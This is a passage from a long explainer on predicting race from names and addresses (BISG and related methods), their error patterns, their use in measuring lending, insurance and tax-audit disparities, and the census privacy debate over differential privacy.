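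A stricter comparison gave a similar ranking. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (Decter-Frain, 2022) used 26 million voters from Florida, Georgia, North Carolina and California, training each model on three states and testing it on the fourth. Given first name, middle name, surname and block, every model classified individuals better than the Bayesian formula did with the same information. A simple regression did about as well as the more complex models. For estimating the racial make-up of whole tracts, however, the formula was competitive with the models, and in Florida it was among the best methods.

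### Errors by racial group

Error rates differ greatly between groups, which a single overall accuracy figure does not show. In *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, Argyle and Barber (2023) gave voters in Florida and North Carolina the label with the highest BISG probability, using surname, tract and political party. Imai and colleagues did the same for six Southern states, using surname and block. The table shows the share of each group that got the wrong label.

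| Self-reported race | Florida | North Carolina | Six Southern states |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6.7% | 6.9% | 6.1% |
| Black | 33.5% | 34.1% | 36.4% |
| Hispanic | 15.1% | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| Asian | 47.5% | 34.0% | 46.6% |
| Other | 99.7% | 99.4% | 94.9% |

BISG misses about a third of Black voters and between a third and a half of Asian voters. It almost never identifies anyone in the "Other" group, because few surnames or neighbourhoods make that the most probable category.

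BISG also makes the opposite error, labelling people as members of a group they don't belong to. By Argyle and Barber's figures, only about 57% of the Florida voters it labelled Asian were Asian, and about 79% of the North Carolina voters it labelled Black were Black. Argyle and Barber consider BISG very good at avoiding this error, since it labelled only 0.8% of Florida's non-Asian voters as Asian. But 98% of the state's voters are not Asian, so even this small rate produces many mistakes.

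### Black voters in prosperous areas

Argyle and Barber found that, within most groups, the error rate also varied with the median income of the voter's tract. BISG mislabelled nearly half of Black voters in tracts with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000, and almost all Black voters in the richest tracts. The pattern was weaker for Hispanic voters. BISG mislabelled about half of Asian voters at every income level. It mislabelled White voters most often in the poorest tracts.

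This happens because BISG, like prediction from an address alone, misses people whose racial group is outnumbered where they live. Surnames common among both Black and White people, such as Johnson and Brown, do little to offset this. Rich tracts are mostly White, so BISG tends to miss people of other races who live there.

Dasanaike and Imai put the 2020 population at 12.1% Black and 57.8% White. If we combine these shares with the surname figures above and ignore other groups, BISG labels a Johnson Black only if the area has at least one Black resident for every three White residents. In a tract that is 85% White and 5% Black, BISG gives every Johnson about a 15% chance of being Black, so it mislabels all the Black Johnsons who live there.

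The people BISG labels Black are therefore unrepresentative of Black people overall. In North Carolina, 58% of Black voters lived in a tract where another group was the largest, but only 33% of voters labelled Black did. The median tract income was about $48,400 for Black voters and $41,200 for those labelled Black.

To reduce misclassification, Argyle and Barber feed the BISG probabilities and facts about the voter and the neighbourhood into a *random forest*, a model that averages many decision trees. They trained it on Florida voters and weighted errors on minorities more heavily. In North Carolina, the share of Black voters with the wrong label fell from 34% to 27%, while the share for White voters rose from 6.9% to 8.3%. In some prosperous tracts, the error rate for Black voters fell by nearly half.

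Dasanaike and Imai found the same link with income among voters with unlisted surnames, but it weakened considerably once eBISG supplied information about the names. They conclude that the problem comes largely from the uninformative substitute for missing names and is not built into BISG. This conclusion seems too strong, because their test covers only the eighth of voters with unlisted surnames. Johnson and Brown are listed, so better data on rare names would not help classify a Black voter named Johnson in a rich suburb.

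### Women who took a husband's surname

A surname a woman takes at marriage indicates her husband's background. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, November 2026) measures how much this matters, using data on more than 38 million voters in six Southern states. The table shows the share of voters BIFSG labelled correctly.

| Self-reported race | Women | Men |
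|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |

Among Hispanic voters, the gap between the sexes grows from 2.5 percentage points at ages 18 to 25 to 9.7 points at ages 36 to 50, as one would expect if marriage caused it. Asian women have a gap of 5.6 points even in the youngest group, so marriage may not fully explain theirs.

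Voter files do not record marriages, so Dasanaike treated a man and a woman of similar age at the same address as a couple if neither could be paired with anyone else there. By this measure, 13.1% of Asian women and 5.8% of Hispanic women had the surname of a partner of another race.

North Carolina's files allow a more direct test, because successive editions from 2005 to 2026 show the surname a woman had before she changed it. Dasanaike predicted each woman's race twice, once from each surname. The earlier surname was far more accurate for women whose partner was of another race, raising the share of correct labels from 10.9% to 50.6% for Hispanic women and from 13.5% to 40.1% for Asian women. It was slightly less accurate than the current one for women whose partner was of the same race. Because the test compares two predictions for the same woman, it is hard to attribute the errors to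 her neighbourhood or first name.

Married surnames explain only part of the gap. Leaving out women whose surname comes from a partner of another race narrows the gap from 9.6 to 4.9 points for Asian voters and from 6.8 to 4.0 points for Hispanic voters. Dasanaike does not identify the source of the rest.

The best fix is to use the maiden name, but analysts often cannot find it. Many Southern women keep it as a middle name. Among women who share a partner's surname, 42% in North Carolina have a middle name that looks like a surname, compared with 15% in Florida. Some of these are family names given at birth, since 12% of the equivalent men in North Carolina have one too. Dropping the married surname and relying on first name and area improves predictions for women with a partner of another race, but worsens them for the larger number whose partner is of the same race.

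These women also differ politically from others of their race, so the errors can distort comparisons between groups even with BIRDiE, a method designed to correct for imperfect predictions.

In Lebanon, the same problem affects the address. A married Lebanese woman keeps her family's surname, but the state moves her registration to her husband's ancestral locality. Dasanaike predicted the religious sect of women registered on another sect's list. The name alone gave the right sect for 52% of them, but adding the locality reduced this to 29%.

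### Beyond the Southern voter files

Almost all these error rates come from registered voters in the South. Non-citizens cannot register, so the files leave out many Hispanic and Asian immigrants. The South's population is also unusual. In Decter-Frain's data, Asian voters made up 1% to 2% of the electorate in the three Southern states and 16% of the California sample. That sample includes only the voters who report their race, about a fifth of the state's total. Florida has many people of Cuban origin, while most Hispanic Californians are of Mexican origin, and the two groups may have different surnames.

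Models trained on data from the South reflect the South's racial mix. Decter-Frain found that models trained on the three Southern states underestimated the probability that Asian Californians were Asian. When Chalavadi and colleagues applied LSTM+Geo, trained on Florida and North Carolina, to Paycheck Protection Program borrowers across the country, its accuracy fell from 88.7% to 84.4%. With XGBoost added, accuracy by state ranged from 96.5% in Nebraska and Iowa to 73.6% in Washington and 69.5% in Hawaii. The data account for part of this range, because high accuracy is easier to reach in states where nearly everyone is White and some of the addresses belong to businesses.

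The direction of BISG's errors can vary by state. Decter-Frain found that BISG estimated the White share of Florida tracts well but overestimated it in the other three states. It underestimated the Black share in all three Southern states and overestimated it in California. He gives the example of a study of the 1992 Los Angeles riots that defended its use of BISG partly by citing the method's low rate of false positives for Black voters in Florida. He advises collecting some self-reported race data from the population under study and testing the predictions against it.

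## Using predicted race to measure discrimination

Analysts usually predict race to compare how a lender, an insurer or a public agency treats different groups. Errors in the predictions can make the gap between groups look too small or too large. If a method mislabelled people at random, each labelled group would contain some members of the others, and the gap would look too small. In practice, the methods tend to miss Black people who live in prosperous, mostly White areas. If those people also find it easier to get a loan than other Black people do, leaving them out of the Black group makes the gap look too large.

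Whether a gap in outcomes amounts to unlawful discrimination depends on its cause and on the law. An analyst has to get the size of the gap roughly right before anyone can argue about its cause.

### Two lenders in one town

Suppose all 1,000 residents of the ten-block town, which has eight mostly White blocks and two mostly Black blocks, apply to two lenders for a loan. The place-based lender approves 80% of applicants from the mostly White blocks and 50% from the mostly Black blocks, whatever their race. The race-based lender approves 80% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants on every block. The analyst knows each applicant's block and whether each lender approved them, but not their race.

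| | Place-based lender | Race-based lender |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate on mostly White blocks | 80% | 78% |
| Approval rate on mostly Black blocks | 50% | 64% |
| True approval rate, White applicants | 78% | 80% |
| True approval rate, Black applicants | 60% | 60% |
| True gap | 18 points | 20 points |
| Gap found by thresholding | 30 points | 14 points |
| Gap found by weighting | 18 points | 9 points |

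Thresholding labels every applicant with their block's majority race, so it compares the two kinds of block. This overstates the place-based lender's gap, because a third of the town's Black residents live on mostly White blocks, where 80% of applicants get loans, and thresholding counts their approvals as White ones. The same labels understate the race-based lender's gap. Some people labelled White are Black and have lower approval rates, and some labelled Black are White and have higher ones, so the two groups' average approval rates move closer together.

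Weighting counts each applicant from a mostly White block as one-tenth Black, whether or not the lender approved them. This is correct for the place-based lender, because neighbours of different races have the same chance of a loan, but wrong for the race-based lender, because an applicant it refuses is more likely to be Black than a neighbour it approves. Weighting therefore attributes some White applicants' approvals to their Black neighbours, and the estimated gap is less than half the true gap.

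### Why mortgage data gave opposite errors

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out both errors in general. For weighting with a large sample, the error in a group's estimated approval rate is

estimated rate − true rate = −C / P,

where P is the group's share of all applicants. C is the average covariance, within areas, between belonging to the group and getting a loan. When there are only two groups, the covariance for Black applicants in one area is the Black share times the White share times the Black approval rate minus the White one.

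For the race-based lender, the Black approval rate is 20 points below the White rate on every block. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (−20), or −1.8 points, on the mostly White blocks and 0.8 × 0.2 × (−20), or −3.2 points, on the mostly Black ones. The average over all applicants is −2.08. Dividing by the Black share of 0.24 and reversing the sign gives an error of +8.7 points, so weighting gives a Black approval rate of 68.7% instead of the true 60%. The same calculation gives a White approval rate of 77.3% instead of 80%.

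The formula's only source of error is differences between neighbours of different races. Weighting therefore understates the gap if White applicants generally do better than their Black neighbours, and overstates it if they do worse. One of the paper's examples has a rich neighbourhood where 70% of applicants belong to the advantaged group and a poor one where 30% do. Within each, the lender slightly favours the disadvantaged group. The true gap is 10 points in favour of the advantaged group, but weighting gives 18 points and thresholding gives 46.

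Thresholding has a second source of error, because members of the same racial group can have different outcomes in different areas. If Black applicants in mostly Black areas do worse than Black applicants elsewhere, thresholding inflates the gap because it bases the estimate on the worse-off applicants. Favouritism towards White applicants over their Black neighbours lowers the estimate. Whether thresholding overstates or understates the gap depends on which effect is stronger.

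Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record the applicant's race. They hid the race and predicted it from the racial make-up of the applicant's tract. Weighting understated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, because most people in the data lived in tracts where White applicants were approved more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. Thresholding overstated the gaps, because Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts dominated by their own group were approved less often than those living elsewhere, and this affected thresholding more than the differences within tracts did.

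Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% exaggerated the gap further and increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. The applicants still labelled Black came only from tracts that were more than 90% Black. An analyst who wants fewer wrong labels might well choose the 90% threshold and get a less accurate estimate of the gap. But the researchers do not recommend 50% either, because its smaller error came from two opposing errors that happened to offset each other in these data.

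The pattern did not hold for Asian applicants. Thresholding could overstate or understate their gap with White applicants, depending on the threshold, and weighting understated it only slightly. Asian Americans live in more mixed areas, and their average incomes are closer to those of White Americans.

### Mixed groups in car insurance prices

Regulators and companies often put predicted race into a regression, which compares prices between groups while holding factors such as age constant. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested this practice on 1.85 million voters in the 100 North Carolina ZIP codes with the most voters. The state's voter files record each person's race. The researchers assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium that a price-comparison website listed for their ZIP code, age group and sex. These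 premiums all assumed a driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord.

The prices are therefore not what these people paid, and they cannot show whether insurers treat individual drivers differently. However, the racial gap in these prices is known, so it can be used to check a method. The researchers labelled each voter with the most probable group according to BIFSG, the version of BISG that adds first names. They then compared each group's average premium with that of White voters.

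| Group | Extra monthly premium by reported race | Expected from mixing alone | By predicted race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

The middle column shows what would happen if the mislabelled people had premiums typical of their true group. Of the voters labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were White. Xin and colleagues call the 74% "accuracy", but it is precision. Recall was 65%. Averaging the true group premiums over everyone labelled Black gives $2.08 above the White average. The 140,072 Black voters labelled White, together with the other voters mislabelled as White, raise the average for everyone labelled White by $0.37. This leaves a gap of $1.71 between the two labelled groups, about a third less than the true gap.

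The researchers prove that this kind of mixing cannot widen the overall spread between groups if mistakes are equally common in both directions for every pair of groups. They call the errors between Black and White voters comparatively balanced. That seems generous, since 140,072 Black voters were labelled White and only 82,036 White voters were labelled Black.

With the actual premiums, the measured Black–White gap was $3.42, 29% too large instead of a third too small, because the mislabelled voters were not typical of their groups. The labels exaggerated how much ZIP codes differ in racial make-up. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had above the state average, the number labelled Black minus the true number rose by about 22. Premiums also tended to be higher in those ZIP codes, so Black voters with high premiums were more likely to be labelled correctly by BIFSG. As with the place-based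 lender in the town, thresholding exaggerated the difference between races because outcomes differed between places.

Controlling for other factors did not remove the overstatement. After adjusting for age and sex, the Black–White gap was $2.55 by reported race and $3.26 by predicted race. Adding each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment reduced the gaps to $1.74 and $2.27, so the overstatement remained about 30%. The adjusted gaps for Hispanic and Asian voters were within six cents of those by reported race. An auditor without reported race would have had no way to know which gaps were accurate.

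### Reporting every gap that fits

The analyst has one set of records linking addresses to loan decisions and another linking addresses to race, but none linking race directly to the decisions. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that such records generally cannot determine the racial gap in loan decisions, however many applicants they cover. The gap can be determined only if the available information determines everyone's race or everyone's outcome, or if the analyst adds an assumption that the data cannot confirm.

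Without assumptions, the analyst can still calculate the largest and smallest gaps that fit the records. For two groups, this is the same method of bounds used to limit how many owners of a make of car could be Black. On one of the town's mostly White blocks, the place-based lender refuses 20 of the 100 applicants, so it could have refused all ten Black applicants or none of them. On a mostly Black block, it refuses 50 of the 100 applicants, so between 30 and 50 of the 80 Black applicants must have got loans.

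Across the town, between 60 and 180 of the 240 Black applicants got loans, or 25% to 75%. The more loans went to Black applicants, the fewer went to White applicants, whose approval rate could be anywhere from 74% to 89%. The true gap is 18 points, but the records are consistent with any gap from 64 points in favour of White applicants to one point in favour of Black applicants. For the race-based lender, the range runs from 51 points in favour of White applicants to 15 in favour of Black applicants. Both ranges include zero, so the records alone do not prove that either lender's approval rates differ by race.

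Kallus and colleagues found similarly wide ranges in a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications from people earning up to $100,000 a year. They predicted race from county, income or both. Every range contained both the true gap and zero, and adding income to county barely narrowed the range. Sampling error was small, so more applications would have narrowed the ranges very little. The researchers also tried assuming that racial gaps change only gradually as income rises. With income as the only predictor, the results then suggested that White applicants were approved at a higher rate than Black applicants, or at about the same rate.

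Counties are a hard test because they are large and mixed. Blocks and surnames would give narrower ranges, but the public mortgage data contain no names, so the researchers could not try BISG itself. They got more definite answers in a medical example of 4,891 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. The proxy was a set of genetic variants strongly related to both race and the dose a patient needs. The bounds showed that a dosing formula was less likely to correctly recommend a high dose for Asian patients than for others.

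Wide bounds are of limited use to a regulator deciding whether to open a case, but they accurately reflect what can be concluded from the records. Any method that gives a single figure has to add an assumption.

### Regression on the probabilities

Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, assume that an applicant's surname and address tell the analyst nothing more about approval once race is known. The expected approval rate for anyone with probability p of being Black is then

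bp + w(1 − p),

where b is the true approval rate for Black applicants and w the rate for White applicants. The analyst finds the b and w that best fit all the decisions, using ordinary least squares (which minimises the squared errors) or maximum likelihood (which makes the observed decisions as probable as possible). The extension to several racial groups is straightforward.

When the probabilities come only from block shares, this is Goodman's regression again. It correctly gives a 20-point gap for the race-based lender. For the place-based lender, the equations 0.80 = 0.1b + 0.9w and 0.50 = 0.8b + 0.2w give a gap of 43 points instead of 18. The regression attributes the whole difference between blocks to race, whereas weighting attributes none of the difference within blocks to race. The blocks' approval rates cannot show which method is right, because a lender that approved 84% of White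 applicants and 41% of Black applicants everywhere would produce the same 80% and 50%.

Fisher and colleagues cite a simulation by Pace (2021) that shows the same weakness. The regression was accurate when a fee depended directly on the borrower's race, and clearly wrong when the fee depended on the median income of the borrower's block group. They propose leaving out the address and predicting race from surname alone. The assumption then concerns only surnames, so a lender's treatment of neighbourhoods matters less. But the estimates become less precise, and the method can still fail if people of the same race with different surnames live in different kinds of area.

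They tested their approach on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, measuring the ratio of the Black approval rate to the White one. The typical error fell from 10.6 percentage points with weighting to 2.2 with their method. The improvement comes partly from the regression and partly from replacing the national racial mix used in BISG with one adjusted for income, to match mortgage applicants better. The test was also partly simulated, and real surnames may fit the assumption less well.

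In the town, weighting and regression give gaps of 18 and 43 points for the place-based lender, and 9 and 20 points for the race-based lender. The true gap lies between the two figures for each lender. This will also be true elsewhere if two conditions hold on average. White applicants must do at least as well as Black applicants with the same predicted probability of being Black, and among applicants of the same race, those with a higher probability must do no better than those with a lower one. An analyst who finds both conditions plausible can report the two figures as a range, which will usually be much narrower than bounds calculated without any assumptions.

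### Using surnames to separate race from place

BIRDiE stands for Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation. An *instrument* is a variable that is related to the cause and affects the outcome only through it. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* uses surname as the instrument for race. The method assumes that among people of the same race who live in the same area and share any other recorded characteristics, those with different surnames have the same chance of the outcome.

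This lets the analyst compare neighbours. Suppose that in one area, applicants named Washington have a 90% chance of being Black and applicants named Olson a 10% chance. If the lender approves 62% of the Washingtons and 78% of the Olsons, the assumption implies approval rates of 60% for Black applicants and 80% for White applicants there. If it approves 50% of both, the assumption implies that the two races have the same approval rate in that area. With enough informative surnames, BIRDiE can distinguish the town's two lenders if the analyst uses a version that lets approval rates differ between areas.

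The software does this for thousands of surnames at once. It first uses the BISG probabilities to estimate the outcome rates for each race. It then uses each person's outcome to revise their racial probabilities. For example, a refusal by the race-based lender raises the probability that the applicant is Black. The software repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

The researchers tested BIRDiE on North Carolina's voter file by estimating the difference between Black and White voters in Democratic registration. The true gap was 54.6 percentage points. Weighting by BISG probabilities gave 24.1 points. Their preferred version of BIRDiE gave 48.5, which was still too low but cut the error by about 80%. King's method had overstated the gap on much the same question. The researchers also applied BIRDiE to federal tax records, which do not include race. They found that Black and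 Hispanic taxpayers were much less likely than White and Asian taxpayers to claim the mortgage interest deduction, and that differences in home ownership could not fully explain this.

The assumption fails if a decision-maker reacts to the name itself, as an employer might when reading job applications. It also fails if a broad racial category, such as Asian, contains groups with different surnames and different outcomes. BIRDiE's estimates would then include some of the difference between those groups as a difference between races.

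Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez found this weakness when they compared seven methods for estimating racial gaps in Fintech lending. BIRDiE ranked first for the gap between Black and White owners and second for the two other gaps that did not involve Asian owners, but fourth for the three that did involve them.

The other six methods, which all used thresholding, made some large errors. BIFSG overstated the Hispanic–White gap by more than 40%. NamePrism, built to guess nationality from names, understated it by about 30%. BISG, BIFSG and the Zest Race Predictor, a commercial developer's machine-learning model, all got the direction of the Hispanic–Asian gap wrong. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez contrast this with a 2022 study of ride-hailing by Rieke and colleagues, in which predicted race reliably gave the right direction. So a method's success with one company's records is weak evidence that it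 will work on another's.

### Tax audits that ignored race

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not use race to choose whom to audit. Because it does not record taxpayers' race, it could not tell from its own files whether audits fell more heavily on one racial group. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) did not observe race either, so in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* they estimated a range for the disparity instead of a single figure. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate for everyone else. According to Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*, a blog post on an early version of the study, the difference was 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points.

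Even the lowest ratio is large, so the main finding holds across the range of estimates. Uncertain methods are best suited to questions like this, because an agency that finds a threefold difference in audit rates has reason to investigate even if it cannot measure the difference exactly.

Much of the disparity arose among people claiming the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places* gives the study's estimate from 2014 data that Black taxpayers made 21% of claims for the credit but faced 43% of the audits of claimants. Those shares imply that the IRS audited Black claimants about 2.8 times as often as other claimants, so a higher rate of claiming among Black taxpayers can't explain the whole disparity.

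Elzayn and colleagues traced the racial disparity in audits largely to a policy choice. The IRS gave priority to finding people who had claimed too much in refundable credits, which are paid even to people who owe no tax, over finding other kinds of underpayment. The researchers calculated what would happen if the audit algorithm targeted total unreported tax instead, while the IRS audited the same number of credit claimants. Black taxpayers would make up a smaller share of those audited, and the IRS would detect more underpayment. It would look more often at business income and less often at whether a claimant's children qualified. Each audit would also cost more, so an agency short of staff might prefer the existing approach.

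### The Ally case

Predicted race has also supported legal action against companies. In December 2013 the CFPB and the Department of Justice reached a $98 million settlement with Ally, a large American car lender, over the prices it charged minority borrowers, who were to receive $80 million of it. Kallus and colleagues note that the CFPB's analysis relied on BISG. Cases against Honda, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota's finance company followed in 2015 and 2016.

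The CFPB set out its method in 2014. It argued that fair-lending reviews outside the mortgage market need some proxy for race, and that combining surname and address works better than using either alone. Other federal banking regulators also allowed proxies in their examinations. The CFPB said statistical analysis was only one factor in its reviews, published its computer code and did not require lenders to copy the method.

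The 2014 paper also discloses choices that could affect a measured gap. The CFPB looked up each part of a compound surname separately, which would help classify someone named Martinez-Vega. But it dropped applicants with unlisted surnames, who disproportionately belong to minorities, so the remaining applicants may not have represented those groups well.

Critics argued that the method was too inaccurate to justify such large penalties. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee called it "junk science" in a 2015 report. In a 2014 study written for a lenders' trade association, Baines and Courchane applied BISG to mortgages for which the borrower's race was known and found that it exaggerated racial gaps. The association had an interest in that result, but Chen and colleagues cite a separate study by Zhang that reached the same conclusion, and they explain how the method can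 exaggerate gaps.

The CFPB's paper did not answer this objection. It tested how well BISG predicts applicants' race, but a method that predicts race well can still mismeasure a gap. Fisher and colleagues point out that the paper does not explain how the regulator turned the probabilities into a disparity. This matters because the choice between thresholding, weighting and regression changes the place-based lender's gap from 18 points to 30 or 43. The critics' mortgage studies do not show how large the error was for Ally either, because its customers and pricing were different.

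### Photographs of borrowers as a check

Later evidence suggested that BISG can instead understate racial gaps. In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024) studied loans to small businesses and estimated the borrowers' race from photographs. They found that BISG made large errors for Black Americans, which made the racial gap in approval rates look 43% smaller than it did with the photographs. Fisher and colleagues report the gap as 1.4 percentage points with BISG and 2.3 with photographs, for applications made through the online marketplace Lendio between 2017 and 2019. The understatement was larger for traditional lenders than for online ones. Some of the difference between the two methods may come from errors in reading race from the photographs.

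The finding is consistent with the critics' mortgage studies because they used different methods. According to Fisher and colleagues, the 43% refers to weighting, which understates a gap when Black applicants do worse than White applicants with similar names and addresses. The studies that found exaggerated gaps used thresholding, which gives each person a single label and exaggerates a gap when Black applicants do worse in mostly Black areas. BISG can mislead a regulator, as the critics said, but it does not always make the lender look worse.

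Lenders also choose their own methods when they test themselves. Upturn's *The Fair Lending Model*, based on 35 interviews with people who work in or around fair lending, found that financial institutions do more to prevent discrimination than firms in most other industries, but that their testing methods vary widely. Two lenders with identical records could therefore reach different conclusions about whether they discriminate.

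How a regulator measures race can also change who gets loans. Greenwald and colleagues estimate that if regulators used self-identified race instead of BISG, lending to Black borrowers would increase but also shift towards affluent areas. A lender judged by BISG gets little recognition for lending to a Black business owner in a rich, mostly White suburb, because BISG is unlikely to identify the owner as Black.

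## Judging the risk to privacy

Every method described so far estimates the probable race of a person who may never have disclosed it to the analyst. A regulator can make this estimate for a borrower, and so can anyone with the free software and a list of names and addresses. In 2021 researchers disagreed publicly over whether such a guess invades privacy, while the Census Bureau was preparing to add random noise to its 2020 tables.

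The two sides meant different things by privacy. One side considered published statistics private if they revealed almost nothing that depended on any one person's answer. The other thought people lost privacy whenever published statistics helped a stranger work out their race, even if the statistics described only their neighbours.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical version of the narrower meaning. Suppose D and D′ are two sets of census answers that differ in only one person's answer. A method of publishing tables is differentially private if, for every table T it might publish,

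P(T, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(T, given D′).

The number ε (epsilon) is called the privacy-loss budget. When ε is small, the published table would have been almost as likely if a person had answered differently, so readers can learn little from it about that person's answers. Meeting this condition requires randomness, so the Bureau added random amounts to the counts.

Suppose a block has ten residents, and a snooper knows that nine of them are White. The snooper thinks the tenth is equally likely to be Black or White. If an exact table showed one Black resident, the snooper would know that the tenth is Black.

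Now suppose the Bureau adds a random whole number to the count of Black residents. The number is 0 with probability one third and +1 or −1 with probability one sixth each, and the probability keeps halving with each further step from 0. A published count of one then has a probability of one third if the tenth resident is Black and one sixth if they are White. The snooper's odds double from even to 2 to 1, so the chance that the resident is Black rises from 50% to 67%. No other published count could change the odds by more than a factor of two, because ε here is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69.

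The same noise hardly affects what a table shows about a large group. On a block with 80 Black residents out of 100, it would typically change the count by about two people, and a stranger could still infer that each resident had roughly an 80% chance of being Black. Refusing to answer the census would not protect a resident much either. Without their form, the table would show 79 or 80 Black residents out of 99, which is still about 80%.

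### Rebuilding the 2010 records

The Bureau adopted differential privacy after its researchers tested whether outsiders could recover individual answers from the 2010 tables. Suppose a block has three residents. One table shows two White women and one Black man, and another shows women aged 34 and 61 and a man aged 47. Neither table lists individuals, but together they show that the block has a Black man aged 47. Anyone with a commercial file of names, ages and addresses could then find his name and learn the race on his census form.

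*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* describes how researchers rebuilt individual census records for the whole country. They treated 34 sets of published tables as a system of equations and solved it for each resident's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. For 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, the published tables alone were enough to verify that every rebuilt record was correct. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families reports that, in the Census Bureau's internal tests, linking records to commercial data could identify more than 52 million people.

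Critics including Francis replied that these figures were less alarming than they looked, because guessing that someone belongs to their block's majority race is usually right. But that guess fails for people outside their block's largest group. The Bureau's researchers studied 3.4 million such people, about 1% of the population, on the perfectly rebuilt blocks and found that an attacker could infer their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy. For these people, the 2010 tables revealed far more than the racial make-up of their block.

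### The noise added in 2020

For the 2020 census, the Bureau added noise to the counts, then adjusted the results to remove impossible figures, such as negative populations. It kept each state's total population exact. The researchers who rebuilt the 2010 records say this method protects against attacks based on reconstruction.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than in the ten-person example. The Bureau set ε at 19.61, and e^19.61 is about 328 million. The guarantee could therefore still hold if a snooper's odds on a guess went from a million to one against to 328 to 1 in favour. JASON, a group of scientific advisers, concluded in a 2022 report commissioned by the Bureau that a budget of this size offers "little guaranteed uncertainty".

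However, a guarantee describes the worst case, and the actual risk can be much lower. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) examined a different set of 2020 figures, those for whole states, which had an ε of 10.6. It calculated that these figures could raise an attacker's chance of guessing someone's characteristic by at most 52 percentage points, compared with a limit of more than 99 under a standard analysis. The new limit is still high, and the calculation doesn't cover block tables.

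### The North Carolina test

Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) tested how the noise affected race predictions in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*. The Bureau had released trial versions of the 2010 tables with two levels of noise. The researchers used BISG to predict the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, once with the ordinary 2010 tables and once with each noisy version. They checked the predictions against the race the voters had reported. For the three main racial and ethnic groups, the noisy tables appeared to give predictions as accurate as the ordinary ones.

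The noise changed the population of an average voting precinct by 18 people in one trial version and 33 in the other, which matters because American courts expect electoral districts to have nearly equal populations. It also changed the predictions for many individuals, even though overall accuracy stayed the same. When Kenny and colleagues reanalysed a voting-rights case about a school board in East Ramapo, New York, the noisy data led them to identify too few minority voters and too few districts where minorities were the majority. They concluded that the noise made the data less useful without making it harder to predict a person's race.

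### Smoking and cancer

Ten specialists in privacy and cryptography, including Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, replied within weeks. Their paper, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021), compared BISG to medical research. Studies of many patients have shown that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who learns that a particular man smokes can therefore conclude that he has a higher risk of cancer, but the studies did not violate his privacy, and they may have finished before he was born. If this counted as a privacy violation, so would science in general.

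On this view, BISG applies a statistical relationship between names, places and race to anyone with a given name in a given place. If a woman moves across the country, her prediction changes even though her race does not. Bun and colleagues therefore saw the North Carolina result as a success, because the noise protected individual answers but preserved a useful statistical pattern.

Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022), in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*, accepted that BISG does not violate differential privacy, but argued that the public may care about a different risk. They measured *absolute disclosure risk*, the probability that an outsider can correctly identify someone's characteristic using the published data and anything else the outsider knows. The JASON report had also advised the Bureau to focus on whether its data let an outsider make more accurate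 inferences about people than they could without them.

The researchers then measured how much the census tables add to a prediction based on names, using the final noise level.

| Names used | Wrong labels without block tables | Wrong labels with noisy block tables | Largest change in one voter's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 40.9% | 15.5% | 797-fold |
| First name and surname | 27.5% | 12.4% | 970-fold |
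| First, middle and surname | 19.0% | 10.2% | 1,078-fold |

Even with all three names, adding the noisy tables almost halved the errors. The last column describes only the voter whose prediction changed most. A 1,078-fold change could mean that the predicted probability of a voter's true race rose from 0.05% to 54%. Typical changes were much smaller. With all three names, the average was about twofold for White voters and 14-fold for Asian voters.

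The top row probably exaggerates how much the census adds. About two-thirds of North Carolina's registered voters are White, so labelling everyone White would produce fewer errors than the surname-only predictions did. But the predictions without block tables already use the Bureau's national table of race by surname, which is also census data.

### Testing both positions

The two sides largely agree on the facts but differ over what to compare. Kenny and colleagues compare what an outsider can infer with and without the census tables, whereas differential privacy is based on comparing what the outsider can infer with and without one person's answer.

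For most people, their own census answer hardly affects the prediction. Mary Johnson of Essex County would be given almost the same probability of being Black if she had never returned a form, because the prediction comes from other people's answers. The Bureau has therefore not revealed what she wrote, and in this sense Bun and colleagues are right. But this also means that she can't protect herself by refusing to take part. Although the Bureau promises to keep her answers confidential, a stranger can guess her race without them.

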